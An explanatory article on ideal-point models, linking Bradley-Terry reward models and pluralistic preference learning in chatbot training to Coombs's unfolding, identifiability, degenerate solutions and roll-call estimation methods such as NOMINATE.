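# Ideal-point models in political science and in reward learning

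## Preference comparisons, reward models and ideal points

An ideal-point model is a statistical model of choice that places people and items in one space. It assumes that each person prefers the items closest to their own point, called the ideal point. Items may be bills before a parliament, statements in a survey or answers from a chatbot. The psychologist Clyde Coombs built such models from people's rankings around 1950, and political scientists estimate them from legislators' recorded votes. Since 2024, some AI researchers have used them to represent users who disagree about what a good answer is. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this connects AI training directly to political science and psychometrics.

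### One score per response

Chatbot developers cannot easily write down what makes an answer good, so they show people a prompt and two responses and ask them to pick the better one. They use a large collection of these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use the scores to train or steer the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the reward model is a language model with an added final layer. The network represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the final layer turns that list into a single score.

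What ties scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If responses $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the chance that a person prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, and it changes them more when the current scores made the choice look unlikely. People don't have to rate responses on an absolute scale, which helps explain why the formula has lasted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as the most common objective for reward models.

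Statisticians also use the formula to rate players from the results of their games, where its assumptions are easy to accept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that a player has some fixed ability and a game involves some luck. Luck is therefore a fair explanation when the weaker player wins. The same explanation seems odd when the formula is used to score responses instead of players. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B. The model fits this with a score gap of about 0.4, and it fits equally well whether everyone slightly favors A but sometimes chooses B, or 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B. In the second case, a single score per response cannot represent the preference of the 40 people, so the model counts their choices as bad luck for A.

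More comparisons of the same sort do not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. (A developer who records which user made which choice has more to go on.)

When people differ, scores fitted to their pooled comparisons rank responses by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that here means the average probability that a response wins against the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows this for unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs. The ranking can differ from one based on average benefit. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot has users who mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program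 for low-income students, but the few who need it need it badly. Responses that leave the grant out therefore win more comparisons, even though mentioning it does more good on average.

The same researchers used a public dataset in which half the labels favor helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on all the data, then tested the three on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the pooled model for 25.1%. The conflict here was between two sets of labeling instructions rather than between kinds of people, but training on data that doesn't identify the instructions behind each label creates the same problem as training on data that doesn't identify the user.

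The formula implies that a pair on which annotators disagree should get nearly equal scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models instead gave such pairs score gaps much like those of pairs on which annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. The disagreement can therefore be missing from the scores entirely.

Several methods can represent the differences between people's preferences that a single reward score leaves out. Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a distribution of scores for each response, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a collection of reward functions. An ideal-point model gives each user a location.

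### Ideal points

Write $x$ for the position of an item and $a$ for a person's ideal point, each a list of coordinates in the same space. The usual formula for how much the person likes the item, their utility, is

$$u(x) = -\lVert x - a \rVert^2$$

The utility is minus the sum of the squared differences between the item's coordinates and those of the person's ideal point. It is zero at the ideal point and negative everywhere else. Because the differences are squared, it falls faster the farther the item is from the ideal point. Moving an item from distance 1 to distance 2 lowers the utility by 3, and moving it from 2 to 3 lowers it by 5.

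Replacing the score $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with $u$ gives a model of choice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), who describe a reward model built this way in *PAL*, point out that the ideal-point model with a logistic curve is a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a distance. They add that this alone does not account for disagreement, because one ideal point for everybody still implies one true ranking for everybody, with noise around it. The model can represent disagreement only if different users get different values of $a$.

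Spatial models of voting began with Hotelling's (1929) *Stability in Competition*, which placed two sellers on a line of customers and found that the second gains by setting up close to the first. Hotelling added that the line could also measure the sourness of cider, with each buyer worse off the more the cider differs from what they want, and he thought the two American parties were copying each other's platforms for the same reason. Duncan Black applied the idea to committees in 1948. He arranged motions along a line and assumed single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member has one best point and prefers the nearer of two motions on the same side of it. With an odd number of members and majority rule, the median member's best point then beats every alternative, though Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that this fails once candidates differ in more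 than one dimension. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, used Hotelling's line, numbered it from 0 to 100 and assumed that voters have single-peaked preferences. In his model, the parties converge on the center only if enough voters are there, and they move apart if the electorate is polarized.

Single-peakedness is a weaker assumption than the squared-distance formula. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains that two voters with single-peaked preferences and the same ideal point can still disagree about a pair of options on opposite sides of it. The distance formula rules this out because it treats equal steps to the left and right as equally bad, so the ideal point determines every preference. Real preferences may well be asymmetric. For example, a reader who wants a 300-word answer might prefer 400 words to 200,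 which the formula cannot represent if length is measured in words.

### Two users and three responses

Suppose a chatbot can give three responses to a question, and that they lie at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line that runs from brief to detailed. One user has an ideal point at 0.2 and another at 0.9. The squared-distance formula gives these utilities:

| Response | User at 0.2 | User at 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
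| 0 | −0.04 | −0.81 | −0.425 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.125 |
| 1 | −0.64 | −0.01 | −0.325 |

The user at 0.2 ranks the responses 0, 0.5, 1, and the user at 0.9 ranks them 1, 0.5, 0. Their average utility is highest for 0.5, which is neither user's first choice. This is because the average equals $-(x - 0.55)^2 - 0.1225$, which is the utility of a hypothetical user at 0.55, halfway between the two, minus a constant.

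A response at 0.5 is a sensible compromise if both users must receive the same one, since neither loses much. If the chatbot can answer them separately, it should give one user 0 and the other 1, but the averaged score doesn't show that option.

The win for 0.5 also depends on noise in the users' choices, not only on their rankings. If both users always choose the response with the higher utility, every pair of responses splits one to one, and a pooled Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. If they choose with logistic noise, each sometimes picks the response they like less. Over many comparisons, 0.5 then beats 0 in about 57% of cases and 1 in about 55%, so the pooled model gives it the highest score. This happens because users make more errors when their preference is weaker. The user at 0.2 barely distinguishes 0 from 0.5 and picks between them almost at random, while the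 user at 0.9 clearly prefers 0.5 to 0 and usually picks it.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for comparisons between sequences of actions. Choices with this sort of noise reveal how large the differences in reward are, while error-free choices reveal essentially only an order. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends very heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

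### What the data can settle

A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and no thermometer could show which number is the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* treat the choice of scale as a matter of human agreement rather than of facts about nature. Only some statements remain true when the scale changes. If one room is warmer than another in Celsius, it is also warmer in Fahrenheit. But a room at 20 degrees Celsius is "twice as warm" as one at 10 only on the Celsius scale, since the same rooms are at 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

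Statisticians call a quantity identified if only one value of it is consistent with the model and unlimited data. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the usual formal version, which requires that different values of the parameter always imply different distributions of the data. Collecting more data therefore does not fix a lack of identification. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, only the gap $r_i - r_j$ between two scores appears in the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability, and the levels of the scores are not identified even though the gaps are. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, give an example with the same structure, in which the data depend only on the difference between two numbers and infinitely many pairs of numbers fit equally well.

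Versions of a model that differ only in what the data cannot settle make the same predictions about choices between the responses people have been comparing, so any of them will do for predicting those choices. The differences matter when someone reads a fitted number as a fact about a person. The user at 0.2 ranked the responses in the order 0, 0.5, 1, but a user at 0.1 would have ranked them the same way, so the ranking alone cannot show which of the two positions is correct.

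When a chatbot is trained to maximize average utility, the arbitrary scale of each user's utilities can change which response it gives. In the earlier example with two users, if both choose without error, multiplying all the utilities of the user at 0.9 by five changes neither that user's ranking nor any choice the model predicts. But the averages become −2.045 for response 0, −0.445 for 0.5 and −0.345 for 1, so the chatbot would switch from 0.5 to 1. The average depends on this scaling because the two users' utilities have no common unit. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that deterministically turns pooled comparisons into scores can always recover the order of responses by average utility, even with unlimited data.

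Under logistic noise, a user with utilities five times as large would choose more consistently. The user at 0.9 would pick 1 over 0.5 about 68% of the time instead of 54%. This difference fixes the unit of utility only if consistency measures strength of preference in the same way for everyone, because a person who cares a great deal but clicks carelessly would look just like a person who hardly cares.

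Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome. Adding 100 to every Bradley-Terry score is harmless because the best response stays the best. The factor of five is also harmless if each user gets their own chatbot, but not if one chatbot has to serve both users.

A fitted space contains many more numbers than this example, including the positions of thousands of users, the distances between them and the directions of the axes. Any of these may be used to describe people or train a system. For each conclusion drawn from such a space, one therefore has to ask whether it comes from people's choices or from the assumptions the modeller made to fit them.

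## Unfolding: how rankings reveal distances

In the earlier example, users at 0.1 and 0.2 ranked the three responses in the same order, so one ranking cannot determine a person's exact position. Rankings from many people, taken together, can reveal the order of items along a line that nobody specified in advance, and sometimes show that one pair of items lies further apart than another. Clyde Coombs worked this out in a 1950 paper, "Psychological Scaling without a Unit of Measurement".

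Psychologists already had two ways to turn judgments into numbers. Some analyzed correlations between test scores. Others followed Coombs's teacher L. L. Thurstone, who assumed that choices come from a random process and estimated its parameters from how often people chose each option. The Bradley-Terry model belongs to this second family. Coombs wanted to start from order alone. According to *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (Tversky, 1992), a memoir by a former student, he was not fully satisfied with either approach because both needed strong assumptions that researchers mostly could not check.

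In his 1964 book *A Theory of Data*, Coombs classified data by what they compare. "This gray is brighter than that one" compares two items, while "These two grays are more alike than those two" compares two distances between items. In his scheme, a preference also compares two distances, each between a person and an item. A reward model with one score per response represents "A is better than B" as a fact about two items, like "A is brighter than B", whereas an ideal-point model represents it as a fact about two items and a person.

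### Folding the line

Coombs placed people and items on one line, which he called the joint scale. Suppose items A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and a person's ideal point is at 2.5. Folding the left side of the line over onto the right at 2.5 puts the items in order of their distance from the person: C at 0.5, B at 1.5, A at 2.5 and D at 4.5. This folded line is the person's individual scale. The researcher sees only its order, C B A D, and has to recover the joint scale from many such orders, a process Coombs called unfolding.

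A person halfway between two items likes them equally. Four items form six pairs, so there are six midpoints: AB at 0.5, AC at 1.5, BC at 2, AD at 3.5, BD at 4 and CD at 5. These midpoints divide the line into seven intervals. Everyone within an interval has the same ranking, and crossing a midpoint reverses the order of the two items it lies between.

| Ideal point | Ranking | Pair that swaps at the upper end |
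|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | A B C D | A and B |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | B A C D | A and C |
| 1.5 to 2 | B C A D | B and C |
| 2 to 3.5 | C B A D | A and D |
| 3.5 to 4 | C B D A | B and D |
| 4 to 5 | C D B A | C and D |
| above 5 | D C B A | none |

Only 7 of the 24 possible rankings of A, B, C and D can occur. For example, nobody can rank A and D above B and C, because no point on the line is closer to both A and D than it is to B or C. With ten items on a line, at most 46 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings can occur.

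A researcher who did not know the order of the items could work it out from the table's middle column. Only two of the seven rankings, A B C D and D C B A, are mirror images of each other, and they give the order of the items but not which end is left. The other five fit between them in a chain, with each ranking differing from the next by one swap of neighboring items. The swaps occur in the same order as the midpoints between the swapped items.

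That order contains some information about distance. For any four items in the order A, B, C, D, five of the six swaps must come in the same sequence relative to one another. The only open question is whether the midpoint of B and C comes before or after the midpoint of A and D. In terms of positions,

$$\frac{B + C}{2} < \frac{A + D}{2} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad B - A < D - C$$

A person between these two midpoints prefers C to B and A to D, and so ranks the items C B A D. If A and B were further apart than C and D, the midpoints would change places. Nobody would rank the items C B A D, and people between the midpoints would rank them B C D A instead. One person with the ranking C B A D therefore shows that C and D are further apart than A and B, even though nobody gave any numbers.

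The rankings do not show how much further apart they are, or whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. If C moved from 3 to 1.1, the gap between B and C would shrink from twice the gap between A and B to a tenth of it, but the same seven rankings would still occur. Coombs obtained a partial ordering of the distances. He wrote that the new scale "falls logically between an interval scale and an ordinal scale" (quoted in Busing, 2010, *Advances in multidimensional unfolding*).

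Even this much depends on assuming that everyone measures distance the same way. Single-peaked preferences allow eight rankings of four items in a given order: the seven in the table and B C D A. Under the assumption, C B A D and B C D A cannot both occur in one population, but they can if some people mind a step to the right more than an equal step to the left and others the reverse. A researcher who finds both must give up the model or treat one of the rankings as a mistake. Mistakes are likely here, because a person at 1.9 hardly distinguishes B from C, and a single slip would turn the true ranking B C A D into C B A D. Coombs's argument does not allow for mistakes, so anyone applying it to real choices also needs a model of error, which brings back the kind of assumption he had hoped to avoid.

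### Several dimensions

The points equally far from two items form a line in two dimensions, called the perpendicular bisector, and a plane in three. Each person prefers the item on their side of this boundary. In two dimensions, three items at the corners of a triangle have three bisectors, which meet in a point and create six regions, one for each possible ranking. Any set of rankings of three items therefore fits a two-dimensional model. Four items have six bisectors, which create at most 18 regions, so at least 6 of the 24 possible rankings cannot occur. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible rankings, of which at most 916 can occur in two dimensions.

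Coombs and his wife Lolagene, who studied fertility, applied unfolding to the number of boys and girls people wanted. Tversky reports that in every country they studied, the best description of these preferences used one ideal point for the number of children and another for the balance between the sexes, rather than separate ideal points for boys and for girls. People may therefore judge items by different attributes from the ones a researcher uses to list them.

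Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, used the dividing lines to test the model on American voters. Three races with two candidates each give three lines, which cut a plane into at most seven regions, but there are eight ways to vote. At least one voting pattern is therefore impossible under the model, and the candidates' positions determine which. Henry and Mourifié rejected the model for the 2000, 2004 and 2008 elections, even when they let each voter weight and mix the two dimensions differently. But they took the candidates' positions from existing estimates, so they were testing the model and those estimates together, and the model might have fit better with more accurate positions.

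### How many dimensions are enough

Any set of rankings can be fit with enough dimensions. In *Euclidean preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004; journal version 2007) proved that the number needed to fit every possible set of rankings, including those with ties, is either the number of people or one less than the number of items, whichever is smaller. Peters (2016) explains in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* that, without ties, one dimension fewer may be enough when the number of people is the smaller figure. Arbitrary rankings of 100 responses by 1,000 users may therefore need 99 dimensions.

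Both limits come from simple constructions. The one for the limit set by the items places them at the corners of a simplex, a triangle generalized to many dimensions, where all items are equally far from one another. For any ranking, there is a point inside the simplex whose distances to the items follow that order. The construction for the limit set by the people gives each person their own axis. An item's coordinate on that axis is minus its rank for that person, and the person sits far out on the positive side. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, work through a case with two people and five items, in which each person sits at 10 on their own axis. The squared distances from the first person to the items, in the order of that person's ranking, are 137, 145, 194, 200 and 234. The fit is perfect, but it would be for any pair of rankings, so it is no evidence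 that these two people judge by distance.

Small datasets are easy to fit for the same reason. Bulteau and Chen (2022) found in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* that two dimensions are enough to fit any rankings by two people, and any rankings of up to seven items by three people.

With more people and few dimensions, random rankings almost never fit. On a line, the item a person ranks last is always at one of the two ends. If ten people rank three items at random, there is about a 95% chance that each item comes last for somebody, in which case no line fits. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) extended this kind of reasoning to more dimensions in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*. They looked for groups of people whose rankings are shifted copies of one another. For example, the rankings A B C D, B C D A, C D A B and D A B C cannot all fit in two dimensions. When there are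 many more people and items than dimensions, almost every set of random rankings contains such a group.

A model that cannot fit exactly might still come close, so Thorburn and colleagues asked how well a fitted space could represent one more person. In some cases, the model is expected to misorder at least 7% of item pairs for that person. This bound holds only if the fitted population has at least as many different rankings as the space can represent, and if the new ranking is drawn at random from all possible rankings. Real users share many tastes, so they may be easier to fit. For random rankings, the error may be well above 7%, because the proof covers only one kind of obstacle.

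Some researchers have questioned whether straight-line distance is the right kind. The alternatives include city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, and the other $p$-norms, a family that also includes straight-line distance. Zeitlin and Coupette proved that the same number of dimensions is enough to fit any set of rankings under every $p$-norm. That number is the smaller of the number of people and one less than the number of items. For two people, a plane is enough under any norm, and they conjecture that the general rule also holds for all norms. With that many dimensions, we can't infer from a perfect fit which of these distances people use.

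### Degenerate solutions

Fast algorithms can decide whether a set of rankings fits exactly in one dimension. Peters proved that the problem is NP-hard in two or more dimensions, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, researchers choose a small number of dimensions and have a program move the points until a measure of fit stops improving.

The usual measure comes from Joseph Kruskal's work of 1964 on maps of similarities. For each person $i$ and item $j$, the program calculates the distance $d_{ij}$. It then looks for target numbers $\gamma_{ij}$ that are as close as possible to the distances while following the order of the person's ranking. The misfit, called raw Stress, grows with

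$$\sum_{i,j} (\gamma_{ij} - d_{ij})^2$$

The targets are adjustable because a ranking doesn't give the size of the steps between items. They can't go down where the ranking goes up, but they can be equal. Suppose the program puts A, B, C and D on a circle of radius 1 and everybody at its center. All distances are then 1, and the targets 1, 1, 1, 1 are in an acceptable order for any ranking. This degenerate solution has zero misfit, but the map contains no information about anyone.

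Programs often find such maps, or near versions of them. In a standard test case, 21 business students and their wives ranked 15 breakfast items, from toast to jelly donuts. When Busing ran two of the classic programs on these rankings, most items ended up roughly on a circle, with many respondents in the middle. The data do little to prevent this, because they relate people only to items. Bakker and Poole (2011) point out in *Bayesian Metric Multidimensional Scaling* that unfolding gives no distances between two people or between two items.

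Kruskal and J. Douglas Carroll tried to fix the problem in 1969 by dividing each person's misfit by the variance of that person's distances. If all the distances are equal, this gives zero divided by zero, so the degenerate map no longer counts as a perfect fit. Jan de Leeuw proved in 1983 that this is not enough. As the distances approach equality, the misfit and the variance shrink together, and their ratio converges to a finite value that may be low, so nothing stops the program from moving toward the degenerate map. Willem Heiser suspected that the sensible-looking maps in the literature resulted only from stopping the program too early.

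A more successful remedy came from Busing, Groenen and Heiser (2005), in *Avoiding Degeneracy in Multidimensional Unfolding by Penalizing on the Coefficient of Variation*. They proved that a completely degenerate solution exists if and only if the targets have a free intercept, meaning that the program may add any constant to them and flatten the differences between them. This is true of rankings, and also of ratings whose zero point is arbitrary. Variance is a poor defense because adding a constant does not change it. The coefficient of variation $\upsilon$, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, does change. Their program minimizes

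$$S^{\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{\omega}{\upsilon^2}\right)$$

where $S$ is the mean squared misfit, $\upsilon$ describes the targets, and $\lambda$ and $\omega$ set the strength of the penalty. With $\omega = 0.5$, the targets 1, 2, 3, 4 have a penalty factor of 3.5. The targets 11, 12, 13, 14 have the same variance but a factor of 63.5.

The exponent $\lambda$ also matters. Near a degenerate map, $S$ and $\upsilon^2$ typically shrink at the same rate, so with $\lambda = 1$ their ratio can approach a finite value, as before. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the program uses the square root of $S$, which shrinks more slowly than $\upsilon^2$, so the expression grows as the map degenerates.

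The version of the paper in Busing's thesis reports simulations with 30 people and 15 items in a plane. With $\lambda$ and $\omega$ both at 0.5, the recommended defaults, the program recovered the true map from 98% of random starting positions when it had error-free rankings from each person. With a very strong penalty it never did, because it spaced the targets evenly whatever the data. With a very weak penalty and some error in the data, degenerate maps reappeared. The rankings alone don't rule out these maps, so the user has to do so by choosing a penalty strength between the two extremes.

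Some researchers don't see these maps as failures. Edward Roskam, who kept getting items arranged around an empty middle in the 1960s, thought the distance model might be wrong for such data. Van Deun, Groenen and colleagues (2005), in *Interpreting degenerate solutions in unfolding by use of the vector model*, argue that many near-degenerate maps fit well and are informative if read differently. For instance, when a person lies far from a tight cluster of items, only the direction from the cluster to the person matters, so one should draw an arrow instead of an ideal point.

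### Whether a reward model can degenerate

The following is an inference from the formulas, not a published finding. A reward model with ideal points trains on pairs, and its loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's choice. If a user is equally far from all responses, every probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69 per pair, the same as for guessing. The fully degenerate map therefore fits badly rather than perfectly, because training compares the model with the recorded choices and not with adjustable targets that could all become equal.

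A near-degenerate map, in which a user is almost equidistant from every response, can still predict that user's choices well. The loss depends on differences between squared distances, which can be large even when the distances are almost the same. Suppose the responses lie on a circle of radius 10 and a user's ideal point is 0.1 from its center. The nearest point of the circle is then 9.9 away and the farthest 10.1, a difference of 2%. The squared distances are 98.01 and 102.01, so the model gives a response at the nearest point a 98% chance of being chosen over one at the farthest.

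Such a model may still be useful for ranking the responses that users have compared, but it is much riskier as a training signal. In the example, the best response on the circle scores about −98, and a response at the ideal point would score 0. A chatbot trained to raise this score would shift its responses toward the middle of the circle, where no user has judged a response.

Reward models may be less prone to this than classical unfolding programs. A network calculates each response's position from its text, so the positions cannot move independently. A developer could check for it by calculating the coefficient of variation of each user's distances to the responses. In the circle example it is about 0.007, while for error-free data in Busing's simulations it was between 0.4 and 0.6. But those simulations used two dimensions, and distances between random points become more alike as dimensions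 are added. Randomly scattered points in 500 dimensions typically have a coefficient of about 0.03, so a low value alone does not prove that the map is degenerate.

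## Ideal points estimated from roll-call votes

Someone who ranks ten items compares every pair of them. A legislator voting on a bill compares only what happens if it passes with what happens if it fails, and the next vote usually concerns a different pair of outcomes. Nobody records the positions of these outcomes, but political scientists have many votes to work with because the same few hundred legislators vote on hundreds of bills. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) derives a statistical model for such votes from the squared-distance utility.

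### From two distances to one dividing line

Writers on roll calls use $x$ for a legislator's ideal point rather than for an item, and $a$ for a threshold. Let $y$ be the position of the yea outcome and $n$ that of the nay outcome. The legislator's utilities are

$$U(\text{yea}) = -\lVert x - y \rVert^2 + e_y \qquad U(\text{nay}) = -\lVert x - n \rVert^2 + e_n$$

where $e_y$ and $e_n$ are random errors that stand for everything except distance. The legislator votes for the outcome with the higher utility. Leaving the errors aside for a moment, expand the squares and subtract the second utility from the first:

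$$-(x'x - 2y'x + y'y) + (x'x - 2n'x + n'n) = 2(y - n)'x - (y'y - n'n)$$

Here $y'x$ is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The term $x'x$ appears in both utilities and cancels, so no square of the ideal point remains.

The legislator votes yea when this expression is larger than $e_n - e_y$. Clinton and colleagues assume that this difference between the errors follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, which may vary between roll calls. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives

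$$P(\text{yea}) = \Phi(b'x - a), \qquad b = \frac{2(y - n)}{\sigma}, \qquad a = \frac{y'y - n'n}{\sigma}$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which is 0.5 at zero and about 0.84 at one. Statisticians call a model that uses this curve a probit model. A different assumption about the errors gives a logit model, which uses the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry.

The vector $b$ points from the nay outcome toward the yea outcome, and the longer it is, the more sharply the vote separates legislators. A yea becomes more likely than a nay when $b'x$ exceeds the threshold $a$. In one dimension, a legislator at $a/b$ is indifferent, and Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, show that this point is the midpoint between the two outcomes. In two dimensions, the indifferent positions form the perpendicular bisector, as in unfolding.

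Votes can reveal this dividing point, but not the two outcomes on either side of it. If the nay outcome lies at 0.2, the yea outcome at 0.6, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $b$ is 1.6, $a$ is 0.64 and the dividing point is 0.4. A legislator at 0.9 votes yea with a probability of 79%, and one at 0 with a probability of 26%. If the outcomes move apart to 0 and 0.8 and $\sigma$ rises to 1, then $b$, $a$ and every probability stay the same. *The Geometry of Multidimensional Quadratic Utility* (Poole, 2000) explains that legislators make fewer mistakes when the outcomes are far apart, but also when there is less noise.

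In two dimensions, moving the pair of outcomes along the dividing line also leaves every probability unchanged. If a vote divides legislators only by their views on taxes, it contains no information about either outcome's position on immigration.

A vote shows which side of the dividing line a legislator is probably on, and many votes together narrow down the legislator's position. According to Poole, 500 roll calls can cut a plane into as many as 125,251 regions, most of them tiny. On a single line, however, error-free votes would give only the order of the legislators and dividing points. The fitted distances therefore depend partly on the assumed error curve, as reward differences did in the work of Skalse and colleagues.

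### The same formula in educational testing

The formula is the same as the two-parameter model of item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardized tests, with students in place of legislators and exam questions in place of roll calls. A student's ability replaces $x$, and a correct answer replaces a yea. Testing specialists call $b$ the question's discrimination and $a$ its difficulty. Strong and weak students do about equally well on a question with $b$ near zero, so it does little to tell them apart.

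Clinton and colleagues point out that test designers mostly care about the questions, because they need to make different tests comparable, while political scientists care about the legislators. The sign of $b$ also matters less in politics. A negative $b$ on a test question means that weak students answer it correctly more often than strong ones, so the question is probably faulty. On a roll call, it only means that the yea outcome is on the left.

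More ability always helps a student, whereas an ideal point is supposed to be a best position with worse ones on both sides. The same formula fits both ideas because the squared term canceled. A good fit to votes is therefore weak evidence that legislators judge outcomes by their distance from an ideal point.

Ideal points can also be estimated for countries and language models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek support, oppose or abstain on 5,555 United Nations resolutions, and placed the models on the same scale as the countries that had voted on those resolutions. In 2001–2025, the United States was farther from all four models than any other permanent member of the Security Council was.

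### How NOMINATE differs

The best-known estimates of legislators' positions come from NOMINATE, a family of programs that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began developing in the early 1980s. W-NOMINATE is the version that researchers usually run on a single Congress. It also assumes that legislators prefer nearer outcomes, but its utility is a bell curve. In one dimension, an outcome at distance $d$ has the utility

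$$\beta e^{-w d^2/2}$$

where the program estimates $\beta$ and $w$ from the votes. Near the ideal point, this curve is almost the same as a squared distance. Far away it flattens, so the legislator hardly cares which of two distant outcomes wins.

With $\beta = 5$, $w = 1$ and logistic errors in both models, a legislator at distances 1 and 2 from the two outcomes chooses the nearer one 91% of the time under the bell curve and 95% under squared distance. At distances 4 and 5, the probability is about 50% under the bell curve and nearly 100% under squared distance. An unexpected vote by an extreme legislator is therefore less improbable under the bell curve. Clinton and Jackman agree that this helps NOMINATE reduce the influence of aberrant votes, though they doubt that even a large dataset has much information about both $\beta$ and $w$.

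| | Clinton and colleagues | W-NOMINATE |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | minus the squared distance | bell curve |
| Error model | probit, or logit as an option | logit |
| Scale on one line | mean 0 and variance 1, or two legislators at chosen points | ideal points between −1 and 1 |
| Votes left out | unanimous ones | those with less than 2.5% on the losing side |
| Estimation | Bayesian simulation | maximizes the fit over one group of parameters at a time |

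Some such rule is necessary because the votes do not determine the scale's origin or unit. NOMINATE also requires the legislators at −1 and 1 to be within 0.1 of their nearest neighbors. Clinton and Jackman suspect that this requirement is meant to make the results look more plausible.

Estimation is hard because only the votes are observed. For 100 senators and 534 roll calls, a one-dimensional model has 1,168 unknown parameters, one for each senator and two, $a$ and $b$, for each roll call. If either the ideal points or the roll-call parameters were known, the others could be found by regression. The Bayesian method alternates between the two sets, drawing random values that are plausible given the votes and the latest values of everything else. After many rounds, the spread of the draws shows how uncertain each position is. NOMINATE also alternates, but it looks for the best values instead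 of drawing random ones. Clinton and Jackman warn that NOMINATE may stop before it reaches the best overall fit.

For recent US Congresses, the choice between the methods makes little difference. Clinton and colleagues applied both to the 106th House of Representatives (1999–2000), and the two sets of positions had a correlation of 0.996. They differed mainly for the most liberal Democrats. The Bayesian model spread these members out more because it kept lopsided votes that W-NOMINATE discards. A vote in which only a few members oppose a bill helps to separate them from the rest of their party.

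### What a classification rate means

In the same analysis, Clinton and colleagues used 1,073 roll calls with 444,326 individual votes. Their one-dimensional model classified 89.9% of the votes correctly, meaning that it gave the vote actually cast a probability above one half. For 1,007 roll calls, the 90% interval for $b$ did not include zero, so the vote clearly separated legislators along the fitted line. Of the other 66, only two had a margin closer than 60 to 40. They concluded that one dimension describes these votes very well.

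The 89.9% looks less impressive next to a rule that ignores the legislators and always guesses the majority side. If 90 out of 100 members vote yea, that rule is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE:

$$\text{APRE} = \frac{\sum_j (\text{minority votes}_j - \text{errors}_j)}{\sum_j \text{minority votes}_j}$$

The sums run over the roll calls $j$. The majority rule makes one error for each minority vote, so an APRE of 0 means that the model does no better than this rule, and an APRE of 1 means that the model makes no errors.

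Suppose a model makes 10 errors on a 60–40 vote and 10 on a 90–10 vote. Its classification rate is 90% on both. The majority rule makes 40 errors on the first vote and 10 on the second, so the model removes 30 of 50 errors, all on the first vote, for an APRE of 0.6. Similarly, the 106th House's error rate of 10.1% would give an APRE of 0.71 if the minority averaged 35% of the votes, but only about 0.5 if it averaged 20%. Keeping lopsided votes tends to raise the classification rate because they are easy to guess.

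Both measures treat a prediction of 51% like one of 99%. Poole also reports the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the votes legislators cast, which penalizes confident wrong predictions.

All these figures describe votes used to fit the model. The model has no $a$ or $b$ for a new bill until legislators have voted on it, and Clinton and Jackman say that neither their model nor NOMINATE can make predictions outside the sample. Reward models, by contrast, calculate a response's position from its text, so their developers can test them on responses that nobody has compared yet.

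### One dimension or many

In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) analyzed every recorded vote in Congress from 1789 to 1985. They found one predominant dimension and, at times, a second that was significant but less important. Poole later fitted the quadratic model to the 90th House (1967–1968) with one to ten dimensions. The fit improved very little after the second, and he concluded that the right number was almost certainly two.

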